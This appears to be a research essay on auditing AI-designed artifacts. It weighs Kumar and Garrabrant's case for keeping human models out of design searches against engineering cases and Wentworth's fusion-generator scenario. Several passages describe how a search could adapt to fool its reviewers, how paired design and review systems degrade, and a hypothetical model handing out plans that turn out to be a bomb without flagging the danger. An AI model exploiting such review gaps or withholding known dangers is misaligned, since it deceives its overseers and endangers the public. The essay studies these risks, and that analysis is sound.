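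Thompson's tone discriminator shows that feedback on results alone can produce a circuit with one unexplained step. The design rules he left out would have made the circuit easier to understand, and they contain very little information about people. For example, a rule that feedback within the circuit may act only at set moments concerns the timing of gates. This suggests that engineers can sometimes make a system's product understandable without giving the system a model of people. It is weaker evidence that they can do the same for the system's reasoning, which was Shah's concern, because nobody has a similarly compact set of rules for good reasoning.

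### What the engineering record offers each side

Once engineers had noticed an omitted requirement, they could usually state it without describing a person. For example, they could require a minimum buckling load, ban forked wires or reserve clear space above a bolt. If the test conditions were too narrow, they could add a range of temperatures and manufacturing errors. These cases support the hope that people can turn useful tasks into human-independent ones, at least when the product is a small part.

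The faults in these designs were also easy to see. Some of the solar panels visibly hung in midair, the lens system was 23 meters long, and Drela could see six bumps on his wing section. The reviewers' opinions had no effect on the score, so hiding these faults would not have improved it. If the solar search had scored each structure partly on whether a person thought a picture of it looked buildable, a design with its gaps hidden behind other panels would have scored as well as one with proper supports, and might have used less material.

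On the other hand, someone or something had to notice each fault. In the solar project, a coding agent did this, using the kind of general knowledge that a search without any human model would probably lack. Some requirements, such as inspectability, also depend on what people do, so an engineer cannot permanently replace them with a fixed number.

These cases also include faults that a quick review would miss, such as the tone discriminator's sensitivity to temperature and the evolved camera lens's sensitivity to manufacturing errors. No model of people had shaped either design to deceive a reviewer. In the formula above, $b$ can be high just because the reviewer does not know what to test.

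The search that produced Layzell's NOT gate had no information about him, but the gate worked only with his oscilloscope attached, and that was the equipment he would naturally use to check it. An audit can therefore lose its independence even when the search has no model of people. To be useful, an audit of a physical design has to differ from the evaluation used in the search, for instance by using another chip, a finer simulation grid or a different instrument, and removing human models does not ensure that it will.

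### Does a specification contain a human model?

Arguably, ST5's engineers put part of a human model into the search when they used their own judgment to weight the angles. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the difficulty and point out that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. In the conversation, Shah preferred to think of human modeling as a scale from 0 to 10 rather than all or nothing.

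Information about people undermines an audit if it could help a bad design pass. The ST5 weights would not have helped a search find an antenna that impressed the engineers and then failed in orbit. The rule about clear space for tools exists because of human hands and wrenches, but it does not reveal what a reviewer tends to overlook. By this standard, human judgment in a specification gives the system some information about people, but not the kind of human model that undermines an audit. The specification can still be wrong, and a reviewer who shares its author's assumptions may not notice.

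Interactive selection is a harder case. When a Goddard engineer adjusts the target mass until the design looks good, the software contains no model of the engineer, but the engineer's approval still helps determine the result. A few adjustments can do little harm, but if a person chose between thousands of candidates, the surviving designs would adapt to what looks good to that person, much as they would to a model's prediction of that person's approval. Developers therefore need to ask how often human approval affects which designs the search keeps, as well as whether the program contains a model of a person.

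In the stent project, the objective was a physical quantity, but the language model that proposed the designs had learned from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in an artificially generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A team that uses a language model to search for designs therefore gives up some of the independence Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even if its objective mentions only strain. The strain simulation is still a good check on strain, because the language model's arguments can't change its result. The independence matters more for qualities that people judge by reading the model's explanation or looking at its drawings.

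### Can people review designs they do not understand?

Physicists faced this question when they used a computer to design gravitational-wave detectors. These instruments send laser light along arms several kilometers long and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search over a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. The largest version it describes has 463 adjustable numbers. Some settings make a component perfectly transparent, which in effect removes it, so the same grid can represent very different detectors.

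The objective was sensitivity to gravitational waves, with penalties for designs that sent too much light through a component. The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies because using fewer often led to "pathological solutions". Drela had the same problem when he tested his wing section at too few lift coefficients. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the program had found 50 designs that beat the best human ones in simulation. To make the comparison fair, the team had also optimized the numbers in the human design.

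Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early results were "really not comprehensible by people". The team's program dealt with part of the problem by trying to remove components and keeping the simpler design if sensitivity did not drop. Like the rules of digital design, this makes a design easier to follow without a model of the person reading it.

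However, it was not enough for quick review. The physicists needed months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra ring three kilometers long. They concluded that it probably used a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari said that if his students had brought him the design, he would have called it ridiculous. An expert relying on a first impression could have rejected a good design, a risk that gets little attention in the audit argument.

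Mario Krenn had a similar experience with an optical experiment for linking, or entangling, particles of light that had never met. When a student showed him the computer's layout, he was convinced it was wrong. His team analyzed it separately and found that it should work, and physicists in China later built it and confirmed this.

That experiment shows that people can check a design's performance without finding the design intuitive. They can calculate the result by another method, or build the design and measure it. But a measurement covers only what somebody decides to measure. According to The Engineer, Kaushik Sengupta said of his group's AI-designed radio chips that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". A customer can confirm that such a chip is efficient, but to find a danger that no test covers, a reviewer usually has to work out from the chip's structure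 what else it might do.

If reviewers cannot do this, a bad design is as likely to pass as a good one. Then $g = b$, the audit formula reduces to $p$, and passing the review is no evidence that a design is good. Leaving out models of people prevents a system from deliberately raising $b$, but it does not help reviewers understand a design that is beyond them. Even reviewers who could understand the designs might not have time to review 50 detectors that each take months of work.

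### A power generator that is also a bomb

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a design that passes every test its owner thinks of. Someone asks GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. It works as promised. The owner shares the plans online, and many people soon have clean, cheap power. But nobody asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and people eventually discover that it can.

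The physics is right and the generator works everywhere, so the fault is an omitted requirement. This one is much harder to state than a minimum thickness. Let $d$ be the design, $M$ the set of changes that an ordinary person could make to it, and $B$ the set of bombs. The requirement is

$$m(d) \notin B \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

$M$ resembles the condition that a milling cutter can reach every part of a design, but the engineer knows the cutter's exact shape, whereas $M$ depends on what strangers can afford, what skills they have and how inventive they are. An engineer might approximate the requirement with a physical limit, such as a cap on the energy the device could release in a second after any rewiring, but someone would still have to think of bombs first.

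Reviewing the result and running the search again worked for the ST5 antennas, but that remedy is not available here because nobody can take back the generator's plans once they are public.

Wentworth concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want. This is nearly the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's advice. But the scenario does not show that such a model would be enough. GPT-N presumably has one already, because it learned from human text, and it would have answered the question about bombs correctly. Its task gave it no reason to raise the subject. Wentworth would prefer the system's designers to deal with such questions once, in advance, instead of relying on every user to remember them.

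In the discussion below *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, one reader objected that no tool is inherently safe, so a useful argument has to show that the risk is large. Wentworth answered with the story of an airplane with identical, adjacent levers for its flaps and landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the gear while landing, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the gear lever. Wentworth argued that when a system makes a mistake that easy, some users will inevitably make it. The reader found this clearer but still suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people became more careful and built better tools, and saw no reason for that to stop.

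Another reader called the scenario misuse, since the AI did what its user wanted. On that view, the remedies would be to keep powerful models private and limit what they can do for the public. Wentworth agreed that restricted access was necessary but did not think it was sufficient, because a small group of well-meaning users could still ask for a generator, forget to ask about bombs and publish the plans.

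A third objection was that a design is only one of the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. A truck driver has already built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, but apparently without the uranium, as another reader pointed out. Materials are harder to get than plans, and large electricity use attracts attention. These obstacles make the scenario less likely, but they do not affect the logic of the argument, because Wentworth assumes a device that anyone can build from cheap parts. The reader who raised the objection also thought engineered pathogens would be an easier route to mass destruction.

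One reader asked what a system that only imitates human writing would do. Suppose 99% of the people who invent a dangerous generator notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% publish instructions. When asked for instructions, the system would imitate the careless 1%. Even a perfect imitator of human authors could therefore give less cautious answers than a typical inventor would.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) raises a related concern about an AI trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, but it could not help with the research needed to make that AI safe, because its own safety would depend on never thinking about people. The overview also warns that the system might build another that is not confined to technical problems.

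One reader of Wentworth's scenario suggested that an AI should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, it would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved of what cheap generators would do to society. This might have prevented the disaster if the AI looked for dangerous uses unprompted. But it would need a detailed model of the user, and the user would give approval after a conversation with a system whose goal was to proceed. Developers could try using separate systems for design and review. One would design the generator without a model of people, and the other would use such a model to look for ways to misuse the result, with no power to change the design. Each rejection would still push the first system toward designs that the second fails to recognize as dangerous, so the arrangement would work best with few rounds of revision.
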